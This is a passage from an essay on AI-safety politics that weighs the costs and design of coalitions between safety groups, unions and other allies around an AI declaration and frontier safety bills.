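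The declaration's supporters have a partial answer, since many of its principles are specific. The one on superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting a ban, and another calls for criminal penalties. Nguyen reports that at least 94% of those in New Orleans approved every position. But the signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has signed, although in November 2025 he announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may think his project meets the declaration's conditions, or will by the time it succeeds, but other signers would surely disagree.

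The declaration also doesn't rank its principles, so it gives members little help when they have to choose between them. Its call for independent oversight was a reason to accept the audits in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, but its principle that AI companies should not escape regulation was a reason to reject the draft's limits on state laws. Weingarten rejected the draft. *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'* (Kornick, 2026) reports that in March SAG-AFTRA had welcomed the White House's framework for its recognition of human creativity. That framework also called for overriding many state AI laws. Neither union broke a promise, because the declaration had not committed them to anything that precise.

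### Safety language in other hands

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use the language and techniques of safety against regulation. For example, a developer can present its own published evaluations as proof that it is dealing with the danger, and steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that industry controls. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September, saying he supported some guardrails but thought that companies, rather than Congress, should police safety (NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026)). A broad campaign for "safe AI" could make such arguments easier to make, because it popularises the goal without specifying who should check that companies meet it.

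This is a better argument against vague demands than against broad alliances. A small alliance of safety researchers and AI companies could have the same problem, perhaps worse, because the two groups share techniques and often staff. The declaration rejects industry self-regulation outright, and its organisers kept companies out of the drafting. But excluding companies has a drawback. The unlikely alliances in Junk's study included businesses, and Lorenz found that committees valued support from different industries. The supporters the institute named at the launch were mainly unions, religious bodies, campaign groups and think tanks. An insurer's endorsement of independent audits might impress a committee chair more than support from another church.

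Money also divides the alliance. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the Public First network, while the AFT and the professors' union helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that wants to make AI companies' money "politically toxic". All five candidates the committee targeted in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a bad year for their party. If safety groups rely on Anthropic's money and the unions' campaign succeeds, that money may become a problem for the groups' allies.

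### Whether other demands crowd out catastrophe

Seven of the 33 principles are about keeping control of AI, and a few others, such as penalties for catastrophic harm, also bear directly on the gravest risks. Most of the rest concern children, privacy, economic power and everyday chatbots. Politicians can choose from the list and will tend to choose what voters already notice. Around the time of the September assembly, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs. Casar, who also spoke in favour of the superintelligence ban, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios.

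Safety groups can reply that legislators weren't about to pass a catastrophic-risk law instead. Other demands crowd out such a law only if they use up time, money or goodwill that it would otherwise have received. The states provide some evidence that this needn't happen. Illinois passed its frontier safety law in the same year that its legislators fought over data centres, and New York and California have laws on both catastrophic risks and more ordinary uses of AI. Congress has much less time to pass laws, so the worry is more serious there.

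An alliance can also damage its members' reputations. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) called the event an alliance with "the fascist right" and attacked Sanders, Weingarten and the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The site is hostile to union leaders whatever they do, but some ordinary union members will share its objection to Bannon. Safety groups, which want support from both parties, have less to lose from such alliances than a union leader who has to win an election.

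### Designs that limit the cost

Single-issue alliances ask the least of their members. The coalition against the ten-year ban is the clearest success. Voters of both parties also seem to have joined against data centres in November's local ballots, where the industry lost 40 of 41 measures by Gage's count. The closest example of a single-issue alliance seeking a new safety duty is the May letter to Trump, whose signers got a voluntary version. So there is good evidence that these alliances can block things they oppose, but weak evidence that they can win new legislation.

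Safety groups could instead ask partners to agree on a short list of minimum demands that nobody would give up in exchange for a clause of their own. For a frontier safety bill, these might be outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such a list would have given unions and safety groups a common test for the June draft, which had all three. The difficulty is agreeing on the list. Convergence's *Winning coalitions*, a guide for organisers, describes decision rules from unanimity to a simple majority, and argues that a clear and consistent process matters more than the choice of rule. Unanimity protects every member but tends to produce mild demands, as the AFL-CIO's compromise on data centres shows. A majority can agree on more, but the outvoted members may leave.

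The health reform coalition of 2009 and 2010 gave up its demand for a public insurance plan so that the law could pass. That was probably sensible, and it suggests that a coalition should call a demand a minimum only if its members would rather lose the bill than drop the demand.

A coalition could address defection by agreeing on exit terms. It might ask any member that signs a licence or wins an exemption to tell the others, and not to lobby against the shared bill for a year. The evidence for such terms is indirect. Environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership had no agreed way to stop their corporate partners from lobbying against climate bills through trade associations. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 without any written terms, but actors had almost nothing to lose from that bill. Exit terms would matter most for members with money at stake, such as a studio or an insurer.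 They could make leaving more embarrassing, but probably wouldn't stop a group that stood to lose millions from leaving.

Separate bills for separate harms have the best record in the states. Illinois regulates frontier models in one law and discrimination by employers' AI in another. Colorado put many uses of AI into one broad act, then replaced it before companies had to comply. In *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, Newmark and Nownes (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 states and found that state coalitions tended to be small, with ten members or fewer. A short bill with a few committed backers is easier to draft precisely, which fits Junk's finding about quiet issues.

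But separate bills give unions and actors no particular reason to work for the frontier bill, as happened with the FRONTIER Act. Groups could promise to support each other's bills, but the group whose bill passes first would then have less reason to keep its promise. A safety group that accepts such a deal should try to have its bill voted on first, or at least on the same day as the other groups' bills.
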